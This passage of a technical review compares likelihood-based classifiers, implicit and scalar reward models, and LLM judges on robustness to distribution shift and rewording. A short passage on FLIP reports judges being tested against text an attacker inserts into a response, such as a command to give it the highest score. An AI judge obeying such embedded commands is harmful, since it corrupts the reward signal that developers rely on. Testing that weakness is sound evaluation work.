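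One reason is that the most probable point of a distribution can be very unlike its samples. Take an "image" of 3,072 independent values, each from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its log-density is

$$\log p(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i x_i^2 + \text{constant}$$

The sum is close to 3,072 for nearly every sample. Halving the contrast of an image divides the sum by four, to 768, which raises the log-density by 1,152. The log-densities of ordinary samples differ by only about 39. The low-contrast image has a far higher density than any of them, but the model would almost never generate such an image, because there are far fewer of them than ordinary ones. The region where almost all samples fall is called the typical set.

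Another reason is that most of an image's likelihood comes from its texture and background. A smooth, plain image is easy to predict pixel by pixel, whatever it shows. Mackowiak and colleagues found that the most generative versions of their model responded mainly to a small neighbourhood around each point, which suggests that local detail matters more than overall structure for predicting pixels.

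The label accounts for almost none of the likelihood. The purely generative flow in the same experiments needed 2.59 bits for each of the 150,528 values in an ImageNet image, or about 390,000 bits. Knowing which of 1,000 categories the image belongs to can save at most 10 bits on average. A model can therefore have an excellent likelihood and still be a poor classifier. Fetaya and colleagues observed this with flows on natural images, and argued that maximum-likelihood training doesn't properly penalize the flaws that cause it. They also found that using likelihood to detect attacks worked on MNIST but already failed on CIFAR-10.

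### Repairing the warning

A typicality test rejects inputs whose likelihood is either unusually low or unusually high. In the bell-curve example, it would easily catch the low-contrast image. Mackowiak and colleagues applied such a test to distorted ImageNet photographs. They measured the chance that a distorted image gets a more unusual score than an ordinary one, where guessing would give 50%. For their most generative classifier, this was 95% or more for three kinds of noise, but 45% for frost, 44% for changed brightness and 33% for snow. The last three distortions evidently leave the likelihood within its normal range, or even move it closer to the middle.

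An attacker can exploit the same weakness. When the attacker also aimed for a normal likelihood, detection fell from 92% to 75% for the most generative version and from 77% to 37% for the next most generative. The altered images had lower contrast, which apparently raised their likelihood enough to offset the effect of the added noise.

Another repair is a likelihood ratio, which subtracts the log-likelihood under a second model that captures only background statistics:

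$$s(x) = \log p(x) - \log p_{\text{background}}(x)$$

Suppose the background of a typical training photograph contributes −5,000 to the log-likelihood and its subject −2,000. A house number might get −3,000 for its plain background and −2,600 for its subject. The house number's total of −5,600 is higher than the photograph's −7,000, but its ratio is lower, −2,600 against −2,000, so a threshold on the ratio can flag it. It is hard to choose a second model that captures only the background. Choosing one involves guessing how unfamiliar inputs will differ from familiar ones, and a bad guess can remove the signal needed to detect them.

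### From pixels to text

The certificates don't carry over directly to text. An image can change by a thousandth of a unit, but the smallest change to a text replaces, adds or removes a token, and a single "not" can reverse the right label. No measure of distance between texts guarantees that nearby texts have the same meaning. A label-first language model also lacks the source of a diffusion classifier's stability, which is averaging over noisy versions of the input. It scores the exact text once per label.

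The off-manifold conjecture is also less plausible for text, because an attacker who writes well can stay on the manifold. A harmful request in fluent, polite English is ordinary writing, and so is a wrong answer in a confident tone. A likelihood threshold should still catch many random-looking strings, which lie far from ordinary writing. Kasa and colleagues found no general advantage for label-first models on randomly damaged text either, although such damage is much milder than an attack.

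The problems with likelihood do carry over to language models. A sentence repeated fifty times is highly predictable after the first few repetitions, so a language model gives it an unusually high likelihood per token, and only a two-sided test would reject it. Total likelihood also falls with length, so a threshold on it mostly separates long texts from short ones. The label also accounts for very little of the total loss. If a language model's loss is 3 per token, a 200-token comment has a total loss of 600, and knowing whether the comment is toxic can reduce that by at most $\log 2$, or 0.69, on average.

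A developer can get the warning without a likelihood-based classifier, either by using a label-last model, which also estimates $p(x)$, or by running a separate language model alongside any classifier. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma prefer a single model for both jobs, because a separate detector may rely on different features, and an attacker could then fool the classifier without alerting the detector. But one of their discriminative classifiers also modelled the image, and its $p(x)$ detected attacks well even though its decisions were easier to fool.

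## Does scoring a response by its likelihood make a robust reward model?

Among the reward models in common use, the implicit reward model is the closest to a likelihood-based classifier. Its score for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, is a likelihood ratio, although developers normally train it with the Bradley-Terry loss. In tests, it is more sensitive to wording than a scalar reward model, and its results in new domains are mixed. A true likelihood-based classifier would learn separately what good and bad responses look like. No one appears to have published a test of such a reward model under distribution shift.

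Implicit rewards are popular partly because they can be split into a reward for each token or reasoning step, since the log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) notes that developers can get these step-level rewards from labels for whole responses, without paying for a label on each step.

### Accuracy on other preference datasets

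Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained scalar and implicit reward models on the same preference data, using three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They trained on one dataset at a time and tested on that dataset and five others. The scalar model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments on held-out data from the training dataset, which is practically a tie, and in over 90% on the other datasets. On those other datasets, the implicit model's accuracy was 3 percentage points lower on average and 7 points lower at most.

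In one comparison of 2-billion-parameter models, both reward models scored 70.8% on held-out data from the training dataset, but on the other datasets the scalar model averaged 64.1% and the implicit one 59.7%. Since they were equally accurate on the held-out data, the gap is a difference in effective robustness. Lin and colleagues also used each kind of reward model to label new training data for a language model. After two rounds, the language model trained with the scalar reward beat GPT-4 in 13.9% of comparisons, against 11.1% for the one trained with the implicit reward.

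A newer benchmark, *RMGAP* (2026), gives a similar result. An implicit reward model with 8 billion parameters ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly, while four scalar models of similar size ranked 61.9% to 70.0% correctly. These models had different training data, though, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of the design.

### Does an implicit reward model have to learn to write?

An implicit reward model can raise a response's score only by making the response more probable, so it seems that the model must learn to write good responses as well as recognize them. Writing a correct proof, for example, is usually harder than checking one. Several researchers had suggested that this extra difficulty explains why implicit reward models are less accurate.

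Razin and colleagues show that this reasoning is wrong. They prove that an implicit reward model can score every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ while the total probability of correct responses grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 148. If the reference model produces a correct response once in a trillion attempts, the trained model may still need almost seven billion.

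They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every vertex once and return to the start. It is easy to check a proposed route but hard to find a valid one in a large graph. They trained reward models on 1,000 graphs, each with one valid and one invalid route. On 200 new graphs, the implicit model ranked the two routes correctly 99.3% of the time and the scalar model 98.0%. When they had the implicit model write a route for each graph, none of its routes were valid.

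So an implicit reward model can judge responses that it cannot generate. The experiment also shows that it can match a scalar model when new responses use familiar tokens, as they do here because every route lists the same ten vertex numbers.

### How one training step changes other scores

To find the actual cause, Razin and colleagues calculated how one training step on a pair of responses, $y^+$ (chosen) and $y^-$ (rejected), changes the score of some other response $y'$ to a prompt $x'$. They assumed that training adjusts only the last layer of the network. The hidden representations, which are the vectors $h$ that the network computes from a text, then stay fixed. For a scalar reward model, the change is

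$$\Delta r(x', y') = \eta\, g\, \langle h_{x',y'},\; h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-} \rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $g = \sigma(r(x,y^-) - r(x,y^+))$ is close to one when the model scores the rejected response far above the chosen one, and close to zero in the opposite case. The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two vectors point in similar directions. The score of $y'$ therefore rises if its representation is closer to that of the chosen response than to that of the rejected one. Hidden representations largely reflect meaning, so the score of a paraphrase of the chosen response should rise too.

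For an implicit reward model, the change depends on individual tokens:

$$\Delta r(x', y') \approx \eta\, g\, \beta^2 \Big( \sum_{k,l} \rho_{k,l}(y^+) \langle h_{x',y'_{<k}}, h_{x,y^+_{<l}} \rangle - \sum_{k,l} \rho_{k,l}(y^-) \langle h_{x',y'_{<k}}, h_{x,y^-_{<l}} \rangle \Big)$$

The sums compare every position $k$ in the new response with every position $l$ in a training response, and each $h$ now represents only the text before that position. The coefficient $\rho$ depends on the tokens at the two positions. If $v$ is the training response, $p$ the model's next-token probabilities at position $l$ of $v$, and $q$ those at position $k$ of $y'$, then

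$$\rho_{k,l}(v) = \mathbb{1}[y'_k = v_l] - p(y'_k) - q(v_l) + \sum_t p(t)\, q(t)$$

where the first term is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that at both positions the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 and "sure" 0.4, with the remaining 0.1 spread thinly over many other words. The chosen response has "yes". If the new response also has "yes", $\rho$ is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.41 = 0.41, so in a similar context its score rises. If it has "sure", $\rho$ is −0.4 − 0.5 + 0.41 = −0.49, and its score falls. For an irrelevant word such as "banana", $\rho$ is about −0.09. The training step therefore lowers the score of the synonym more than the score of the irrelevant word. The probabilities at a position must add up to one, so making "yes" more probable takes probability mainly from the other likely words.

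Razin and colleagues also prove a theorem for an extreme case. It assumes fixed hidden representations, a small enough learning rate, and training data that both kinds of model can fit perfectly. All responses are single tokens, and no test response occurred as a response in training. The implicit model's accuracy on the test pairs stays at exactly 50%, however good its representations are. Training on a pair with the Bradley-Terry loss changes only the last-layer weights of the two tokens in it, so unseen tokens keep their original weights and their scores remain tied. The scalar model eventually ranks correctly every test pair that a max-margin rule fitted to the training representations would. In real data, most tokens occur somewhere in the training responses, so the theorem doesn't predict the accuracy of a typical implicit model.

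### A test with paraphrases

In the next experiment, Razin and colleagues dropped the assumption of fixed representations and trained all parameters of reward models built from four small language models. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four chosen responses that agreed, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four rejected responses that disagreed, such as "My judgement: no". They then tested the reward models on new phrasings, such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope".

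Both kinds of reward model ranked the original responses perfectly, including on new prompts. On the paraphrases, the scalar models still had an accuracy of 1, but the implicit models had an accuracy of about 0.02, which means they almost always preferred the disagreement.

The exact accuracy probably depends on the choice of phrases. Both new ways of agreeing begin with "My", which began only rejected responses in training, so the implicit models may have learned to give that word a low score. This would still be the reliance on tokens that the theory predicts, but different paraphrases might have given an accuracy closer to one half. The scalar models could have used the same cue but apparently didn't.

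### Chat and mathematics

Razin and colleagues then ran experiments with ordinary preference data and six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. In the first setting, they trained on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of chat responses. They tested changes of wording by having GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test responses or translate them into French and Spanish, and they used mathematics and code as new domains. In the second setting, they trained on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a set of mathematics problems with correct and incorrect solutions. They treated the mathematics problems in another benchmark, RewardBench, as a change of wording, and chat and code as new domains.

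They also tested a verdict-only judge, with the probability of "Yes" as its score. The table gives ranking accuracy in percent.

| Training data | Test data | Scalar reward model | Judge, "Yes" token | Implicit reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same distribution | 75.2 | 71.4 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Changed wording | 66.5 | 66.6 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | New domain | 62.1 | 61.6 | 72.0 |
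| RewardMATH | Same distribution | 97.1 | 97.9 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Changed wording | 98.8 | 91.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | New domain | 50.5 | 56.3 | 51.7 |

After training on chat, the scalar model is more accurate than the implicit one when the wording changes, but its accuracy also falls more, by 8.7 points compared with 4.4. The implicit model's lower score on reworded responses could reflect its lower starting accuracy. Razin and colleagues argue that the ordinary test responses already differ in wording from the training responses, and that this difference also causes the initial gap. This is plausible, since both models fitted the training data almost perfectly.

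The mathematics results are stronger evidence because the two models start out level. On RewardBench's mathematics problems, the scalar model gets 98.8% right, while the implicit model is close to guessing. Implicit models trained on chat scored 73.7% on the same problems, so training on mathematics instead of chat made the implicit model 22 points worse at judging mathematics from a different source, presumably because it learned how RewardMATH's solutions are phrased.

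The implicit model's lead in new domains is less secure. It comes from RewardBench's mathematics problems (73.7% against 51.3%) and code (83.0% against 75.4%), while the two models were level on RewardMATH. When Lin and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on about 100,000 UltraFeedback examples, the scalar version beat the implicit one by 83.0% to 71.7% on the reasoning part of RewardBench, which consists of mathematics and code. When they trained on a different chat dataset, the implicit model led by 73.6% to 62.0%. The result seems to depend on the training data, and Razin and colleagues leave the cause of the implicit model's lead open.

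The amount of training data may also explain part of the gap on ordinary test data. The gap was more than ten points with 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs. With the larger training set, Lin and colleagues found gaps of zero to three points, although they used different language models and settings.

Razin and colleagues tested two other possible causes on one 8-billion-parameter model. The first was that an implicit reward depends on the representations at every position in the response, while the usual scalar reward depends only on the last one. But a scalar model that averaged over all positions behaved like the ordinary one. The second was the implicit reward's use of a reference model, but removing the reference model didn't change the pattern either.

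The judge behaves much more like the scalar model than the implicit one, and it also ranked the agree-or-disagree paraphrases perfectly. Its score comes from a language model's token probabilities, but only those of a verdict that follows the whole response, so a training step affects other responses' scores mainly through their representations. The sensitivity to wording therefore comes from using the probability of the response itself, not from producing the score as text. The comparison is slightly less controlled because the judge had its own loss, which rewards "Yes" for chosen responses and "No" for rejected ones. It also doesn't cover judges that reason before their verdict.

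### Class-conditional reward models

A true likelihood-based reward model would estimate how probable a response is among good responses to the prompt, and how probable it is among bad ones:

$$r(x, y) = \log p(y \mid x, \text{good}) - \log p(y \mid x, \text{bad})$$

By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that the response is good equal this score plus a term for how common good responses to the prompt are. That term is the same for all responses to one prompt, so it doesn't affect their ranking. To train such a model, a developer would fit one language model to good responses and another to bad ones, making each model's training text as probable as possible (maximum likelihood).

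Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, came closest to this. They trained two small sets of additional weights on one language model, one to predict correct answers to multiple-choice questions and the other to predict incorrect answers. They then scored each answer by the difference between its two log-likelihoods. On ARC, a set of school science questions, a 7-billion-parameter model chose the right answer 60.0% of the time before training, 66.3% after training on correct answers alone, and 81.2% with this score. On HellaSwag, which asks for the right continuation of a text, the figures were 83.2%, 84.7% and 96.3%.

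Most of the gain came from a few hundred incorrect answers. Hamdan and Yuret argue that so few examples can't teach a model much science, so they must bring out knowledge it already has. But the incorrect options in a benchmark may share a style, which the model of incorrect answers could learn quickly. The test questions came from the same benchmark as the training questions, so such a shortcut would have worked on them too. The paper doesn't test the method under distribution shift or compare it with a scalar reward model trained on the same answers.

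Other methods use a likelihood ratio without modelling good and bad responses. *Dr. SoW* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compares the probability of a response under two existing language models, one better aligned with human preferences than the other. Across 221 pairs of models tested on RewardBench, accuracy was close to chance when the two were equally well aligned and rose as the gap widened. The best denominator was often the base model, before any preference training, rather than the reference model that the DPO formula prescribes. However, the weaker model represents ordinary text rather than bad responses, and the benchmark doesn't control how the test data differ from the models' training data. *BRAIn* (2024) defines a distribution over responses given that they are good, but derives it from an ordinary reward model and uses it to train a generator.

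### Scoring the prompt instead

Noisy-channel methods reverse the direction and ask how probable the prompt is given the response. The name comes from information theory, where a receiver infers the original message from a distorted signal. Bayes' rule shows what such a score measures:

$$\log p(x \mid y) = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y) + \log p(x)$$

The last term is constant for a fixed prompt, so the score is high when the prompt makes the response much more probable than it would otherwise be. A response can therefore score high because it fits this particular prompt, even if it isn't good.

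In *LEDOM*, Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a language model that predicts text from right to left, so it can estimate the probability of a question given its answer. They combined this estimate with the ordinary likelihood to choose among candidate solutions, and gained up to 6.6% on one mathematics competition and 15% on another.

*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) introduces FLIP, in which a language model infers an instruction from the response. The reward is the word overlap between the inferred instruction and the real one, rather than a likelihood. With 13 small language models, FLIP picked the best of four responses 34.5% of the time on average. The same models scored 21.0% with the best method of prompting them as judges, and random guessing would give 25%.

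Nearly all of that advantage over guessing comes from the part of the benchmark that tests whether responses stay on topic. FLIP scored 59.6% there, but 27.9% on factual accuracy and 27.2% on mathematics. This pattern fits the formula, because a wrong solution usually reveals the problem as clearly as a correct one. FLIP was also more accurate than the prompted judges after an attacker inserted text into a rejected response, such as a command to give it the highest score or a paraphrase of the instruction. The main comparison leaves out trained reward models, so it doesn't show how FLIP compares with a scalar reward model.

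### Why the implicit reward doesn't settle the question

The poor results of implicit reward models are only a partial guide to how a class-conditional one will perform, but some of their weakness should carry over. Suppose a developer starts with two identical copies of a language model and takes one maximum-likelihood step on a good response with the first copy and on a bad response with the second. If representations stay fixed, the log ratio for another response changes by the large bracket in the formula for the implicit reward, multiplied by $\eta$ alone. "Sure" would lose score after a step on "yes" here too, so this sensitivity to wording doesn't depend on the Bradley-Terry loss.

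Maximum likelihood lacks the factor $g$, and its absence matters later in training. In an implicit reward model, $g$ falls to 0.007 once the chosen response's reward is 5 higher than the rejected one's, so the pair has almost no further effect. A model of good responses trained by maximum likelihood would keep learning from every response, raising the probability of "sure" whenever a good response contained it. The Bradley-Terry loss removes this continuing training signal that may help likelihood-based classifiers avoid shortcuts. The theorem about unseen tokens doesn't carry over directly to maximum likelihood, because its proof relies on the Bradley-Terry loss leaving the weights of absent tokens unchanged.

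*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) includes a version of DPO with an extra term that makes chosen responses more probable. As an implicit reward model, this version lost more accuracy than most of the other methods, on UltraFeedback and on two datasets it had not seen in training. But this isn't an adequate test of whether scoring by likelihood makes a reward model robust, because this version still has no model of bad responses and keeps the Bradley-Terry loss.

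Preference data are also a poor fit for a class-conditional model. Annotators only say which of two responses is better, so a rejected response may be excellent, and a chosen one may be bad but better than the alternative. Labelling all chosen responses "good" and all rejected ones "bad" discards the comparison that the Bradley-Terry loss uses. This problem does not arise in mathematics and code, where a solution is either correct or not.

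A fair test could therefore start with correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems. Researchers could train a scalar, an implicit and a class-conditional reward model from the same language model, then compare them on paraphrased solutions and on problems from other sources. We can't predict the outcome even from the success of label-first classifiers on online comments, because a second research group got the opposite result on the same data.

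## Do judges that write out a verdict generalize better than scalar reward models?

When researchers build a judge and a scalar reward model from the same language model, the two are usually about equally accurate on data like their training data. On other benchmarks the judge tends to be more accurate, especially on mathematics and code, and when it reasons before giving its verdict. But rewording the input lowers the accuracy of both by similar amounts, and judges also have biases related to the order and length of the responses.

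### How developers train a judge

The simplest way to train a judge is on the verdict token alone, with the ordinary next-token loss. A judge that reasons first also needs examples of reasoning, which preference data don't contain. To generate these, Mahan and colleagues adapted the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR) method. The language model writes an analysis of each pair of responses, ending in a verdict. The developer discards the analyses with wrong verdicts, trains the model on the rest, and repeats the process with the improved model.

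This filter is weak because there are only two possible verdicts. Suppose 40% of the analyses are sound and always reach the right verdict, while the other 60% amount to guesses. The filter keeps all the sound analyses and half of the guesses, so 43% of the remaining examples are still guesses. Zhang and colleagues found that the filtered analyses were often poor. They got better ones by giving the model a reference solution to use when writing its analyses, and they left that solution out when training the judge.

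The discarded analyses can be useful too. Mahan and colleagues paired analyses that reached the right verdict with ones that reached the wrong verdict, and trained the judge on these pairs with DPO. DPO here shapes what the judge writes, but the score still comes from the verdict, so the judge is not an implicit reward model.

Reinforcement learning does not need a fixed set of examples. *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei et al., 2026) uses it to train a judge of short stories. For each pair of stories, the judge writes a group of analyses, and each analysis earns +1 for a right verdict or −1 for a wrong one. Training makes an analysis more probable if its reward is above the group's average. If six of eight verdicts are right, the average is 0.5, so after subtracting it, a right verdict counts as +0.5 and a wrong one as −1.5. The method also gives more weight to confident wrong verdicts and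 hesitant right ones, and less to confident right ones. Neither this method nor DPO checks the reasoning, so a bad argument for the right verdict earns full reward.

### The first comparisons

Zhang and colleagues tested verifiers, reward models that check whether a solution is correct. A generator wrote up to 32 solutions to each problem, the verifier picked one, and the researchers counted how many of the picks were correct. They built the scalar verifiers and the judges from the same Gemma models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. A judge that answered Yes or No without reasoning did about as well as the scalar verifier, or slightly better. The judge was clearly better only when it reasoned before answering and the researchers averaged its verdicts over 32 chains of reasoning.

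To test generalization, they trained on grade-school problems and tested on harder subjects from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Subject | One solution, no verifier | Scalar verifier | Reasoning judge, 32 chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2 | 74.8 | 76.1 |
| College mathematics | 47.6 | 53.0 | 56.1 |
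| Abstract algebra | 37.9 | 50.0 | 53.5 |

The paper highlights the rise from 37.9% to 53.5% in abstract algebra, but a scalar verifier achieves 12 of those 16 points. The judge's lead over the scalar verifier grows with difficulty, from half a point to 3.5 points. On competition problems, the judge matched the scalar verifier's 32-solution result with only about five candidate solutions. Fewer solutions have to be generated, but checking five solutions with 32 chains of reasoning each takes 160 chains, compared with 32 single passes for the scalar verifier.

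The judges also had richer training data than the scalar verifier, which learned only from labels. Gemini 1.0 Pro, a more capable model than Gemma, wrote the analyses for the mathematics problems. For two string-manipulation tasks, a program wrote perfect analyses, which in effect showed the judge the algorithm. But the mathematics judges' skill did not come only from Gemini, which did worse than they did when prompted as a judge with the same number of votes.

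Mahan and colleagues trained reward models for general chat, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and using 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs, and compared them on held-out pairs and on RewardBench. The judges' scores, in percent, come from a majority vote over 32 samples.

| System | UltraFeedback | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, verdict only | 52.3 | 60.6 |
| Untrained, with reasoning | 67.8 | 75.2 |
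| Scalar reward model | 73–74 | below 78.9 |
| Trained judge, verdict only | 73–74 | 78.9 |
| Trained judge, DPO on its reasoning | 73.9 | 81.9 |

The trained models tie on UltraFeedback, and the reasoning judge leads on RewardBench. But the untrained model already scores 75.2% on RewardBench when it reasons (the paper also reports 77.8%), so the judge had most of its ability on unfamiliar data before preference training. Judges trained only on filtered analyses did barely better than the untrained model.

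Voting may explain the reasoning judge's lead over the verdict-only judge. Mahan and colleagues report that 32 votes added 3.8 points on RewardBench. Subtracting that from the reasoning judge's 81.9% leaves about 78%, slightly less than the verdict-only judge scored. The two were also close on chat and reasoning questions. The reasoning judge's main advantage was on safety questions, where it scored 91.0% and the best model without reasoning scored 81.8%.

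Reasoning made a larger difference in a second experiment, which used training data from mathematics, code and logic. The scalar model did better on held-out data, at about 94% against 90.2%. But on the reasoning part of RewardBench, the judge trained with DPO scored 87.2%, the untrained judge with reasoning 76.6%, the verdict-only judge 70.8%, and the scalar model less than 50%. Voting added about five points, far too few to explain the gap. On the other parts of RewardBench, the trained judge scored 75.0%, three points below the untrained one.

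The source of the analyses used for training also matters. When a model that had seen the right verdict wrote them, the resulting judge matched the DPO-trained judge on held-out data but scored lower than the untrained model on RewardBench. A judge trained entirely on GPT-4's analyses scored 70.5% on RewardBench, compared with about 77% for one trained on its own analyses. Mahan and colleagues suspect that a judge can reproduce reasoning from another source on familiar inputs but writes something different on new ones, where its training no longer helps.

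### The same data without reasoning

In the GRAM paper, Wang and colleagues trained scalar models and verdict-only judges on the same 400,000 preference pairs. Neither kind wrote any reasoning, so this comparison is cleaner. They tested both on held-out pairs, RewardBench, and HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Accuracy is in percent.

| Base model | System | Held-out pairs | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
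|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | Scalar | 69.3 | 74.1 | 76.0 |
| Llama, 8B | Scalar, with added text loss | 72.7 | 77.4 | 79.7 |
| Llama, 8B | Verdict only | 66.8 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| Llama, 8B | GRAM | 70.4 | 85.1 | 85.4 |
| Llama, 3B | Scalar | 68.3 | 72.8 | 76.1 |
| Llama, 3B | Scalar, with added text loss | 65.6 | 71.2 | 72.4 |
| Llama, 3B | Verdict only | 65.3 | 78.8 | 77.2 |
| Llama, 3B | GRAM | 70.6 | 83.6 | 81.9 |

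At both sizes, the verdict-only judge scores two to three points lower than the plain scalar model on held-out pairs but about six points higher on RewardBench, so it has greater effective robustness.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the scalar model's loss gives such a direct training signal that a capable language model overfits to it. In their explanation, the judge's task is harder and its examples more varied because it processes an instruction and two responses in one long sequence. They don't test this explanation separately. Adding a text-prediction loss brought the 8-billion-parameter scalar model within a point of the verdict-only judge on HHH-Alignment, but made the smaller scalar model worse on every test.

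GRAM is a verdict-only judge with an extra first stage, in which it learns to write pairs of responses. The 8-billion-parameter judge scored 80.7% on RewardBench with label smoothing but without this stage, and 85.1% once the stage was added. By contrast, learning to predict text made no difference to the label-last classifier in the 2025 experiment on online comments. The extra stage means more training, which could account for part of GRAM's gain.

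### A larger judge with a different base model

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained scalar reward models and judges that write out a verdict on about 40,000 human-labelled comparisons from *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They tested both on RM-Bench, which pairs correct responses with versions containing subtle errors, and JudgeBench, which pairs correct and incorrect answers to hard questions. Each cell shows percent accuracy on RM-Bench, then JudgeBench.

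| Training data | Scalar reward model | Judge, one analysis | Judge, 32 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 79.9 / 73.7 | 82.8 / 73.4 | 84.1 / 77.1 |
| Multilingual | 82.4 / 69.4 | 84.2 / 72.3 | 85.5 / 76.3 |
| All | 78.5 / 68.9 | 82.7 / 75.1 | 84.0 / 78.6 |

When the judge writes one analysis, it leads the scalar model by two to four points on RM-Bench and by zero to six on JudgeBench. But the two started from different base models. The scalar model was trained from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The researchers tried to train a judge from the same model, but failed and switched to a 49-billion-parameter model that already reasoned before answering.

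The judge may do better on mathematics and code because of the choice of base model. With the multilingual data, the judge leads the scalar model by 9.5 points on RM-Bench's mathematics questions and 7.9 points on code, but trails by 9 points on chat. With the English data, it again gains on mathematics and code and is slightly worse on chat. A base model trained to reason about mathematics and code could produce this pattern even if the judge format had no benefit of its own. The judge also needs over 100 times as much compute per score as the scalar model, and using 32 votes multiplies that again.

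### A comparison on stories

*Rewarding Creativity* reports the largest gap in favour of judges on ordinary test data. It tested a judge and a scalar model, both built on Qwen2.5-32B, on 500 pairs of stories labelled by professional screenwriters. The judge agreed with the screenwriters 68.3% of the time and the scalar model 54.1%. Even a judge built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 64.5%. Reinforcement learning added about five or six points at each size, and the judges already had the rest of their lead after training on written analyses.

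The scalar model's score is suspiciously low. With 500 pairs, random variation has a standard deviation of about two points, so 54.1% is barely distinguishable from guessing, and a scalar model that learned almost nothing is a weak baseline. The judge also had an advantage in training data, because it first learned from analyses that Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote. Gemini-2.5-Pro agreed with the screenwriters only 60.0% of the time, so the judge again outperformed its teacher. The test stories came from the same kind of task as the training stories, so the result is a measure of accuracy and provides little evidence of robustness to distribution shift.

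### Problems with the benchmarks

Much of the evidence for a robustness advantage depends on RewardBench, which contains shortcuts. Its mathematics pairs always put the correct response's answer in a box and the incorrect response's answer under an "Answer" heading. When *reWordBench* swapped the two formats, accuracy on these pairs fell from over 95% to as low as 73%. A model that preferred the heading would score below 50% on the original pairs. Such a preference could explain the scalar model's result on reasoning questions after training on mathematics and code, but Mahan and colleagues didn't test for it.

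Another problem is that GPT-4 provided the preference labels in UltraFeedback and, as Wang and colleagues point out in the HelpSteer3 paper, also decided the correct answer for some of RewardBench's harder chat questions. Those questions are therefore more familiar to a model trained on UltraFeedback than they seem. Wang and colleagues preferred RM-Bench for such reasons, and the judge's lead on that benchmark is modest.

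Rankings can also change when the test pairs do. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, compared ten reward models on responses about which they disagreed most. They rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1 and, for every two models $A$ and $B$, looked for the responses $a_1$ and $a_2$ that maximized

$$\big|\,[s_A(a_1) - s_A(a_2)] - [s_B(a_1) - s_B(a_2)]\,\big|$$

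If $A$ gives the responses 0.9 and 0.2 while $B$ gives them 0.3 and 0.8, the value is 1.2. Claude Sonnet 4 then decided which response was better. The resulting ranking of models differed substantially from that of RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark. One model that ranked far higher on RewardBench 2 came last here, agreeing with Claude on 24.9% of its pairs. The method selects pairs on which two models disagree, so when one agrees with Claude, the other normally doesn't, and the average agreement across all ten models is almost exactly 50%. The low score therefore doesn't mean that the model is worse than guessing in general.

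All ten models in this competition output a number, so it doesn't compare scalar models with judges that write out a verdict. But its results suggest caution about a lead of a few points that rests mainly on one fixed benchmark.

### Rewording the input

*reWordBench* is the most direct test of sensitivity to wording. It applies 28 changes to RewardBench, including paraphrases, typos, added quotation marks and renamed variables in code. The seven scalar models and three judges tested had similar losses of accuracy, and so did small and large models. The scalar model with the highest original accuracy lost first place among the seven under 18 of the 28 changes.

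The models differed in size, base model and training data, so either kind could still have a modest advantage. The three judges also chose between "A" and "B" without writing any reasoning. The result is evidence that generating a verdict token alone doesn't protect against rewording, but it doesn't show whether reasoning does.

The same paper shows that training can repair part of the weakness. The researchers had a language model paraphrase each training response $y$ as $\tilde{y}$, and penalized a scalar model for scoring the two differently:

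$$\big(r(x, y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x, y) - r(x, \tilde{y})\big)^2$$

Here $s$ is the human rating and $\alpha$, which they set to 10, determines the strength of the penalty. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after the changes.

| Part of RewardBench | Standard training, original | Standard training, changed | With penalty, original | With penalty, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
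| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Hard chat | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

The repair roughly halved the accuracy drop on paraphrased chat questions, from 15.3 points to 7.9. Some of that improvement came from lower accuracy on the original questions, so accuracy on the paraphrased questions is a better guide. It rose by three to four points in three of the four parts and fell by two points on safety, which the training data didn't cover. The repair also reduced the average drop on chat under all the other changes, from 15.9 points to 8.3. Adding the paraphrases as ordinary training examples, without the penalty, helped less.

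Some evidence about reasoning comes from robotics. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested models that watch a robot attempt a task and rate its progress from 1 to 5. They kept the recording fixed and paraphrased the instruction, for example from "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" to "After picking radish, place in pink bowl". Their main measure is the share of recordings that receive a failing score (1 or 2) under one wording and a passing score (4 or 5) under another.

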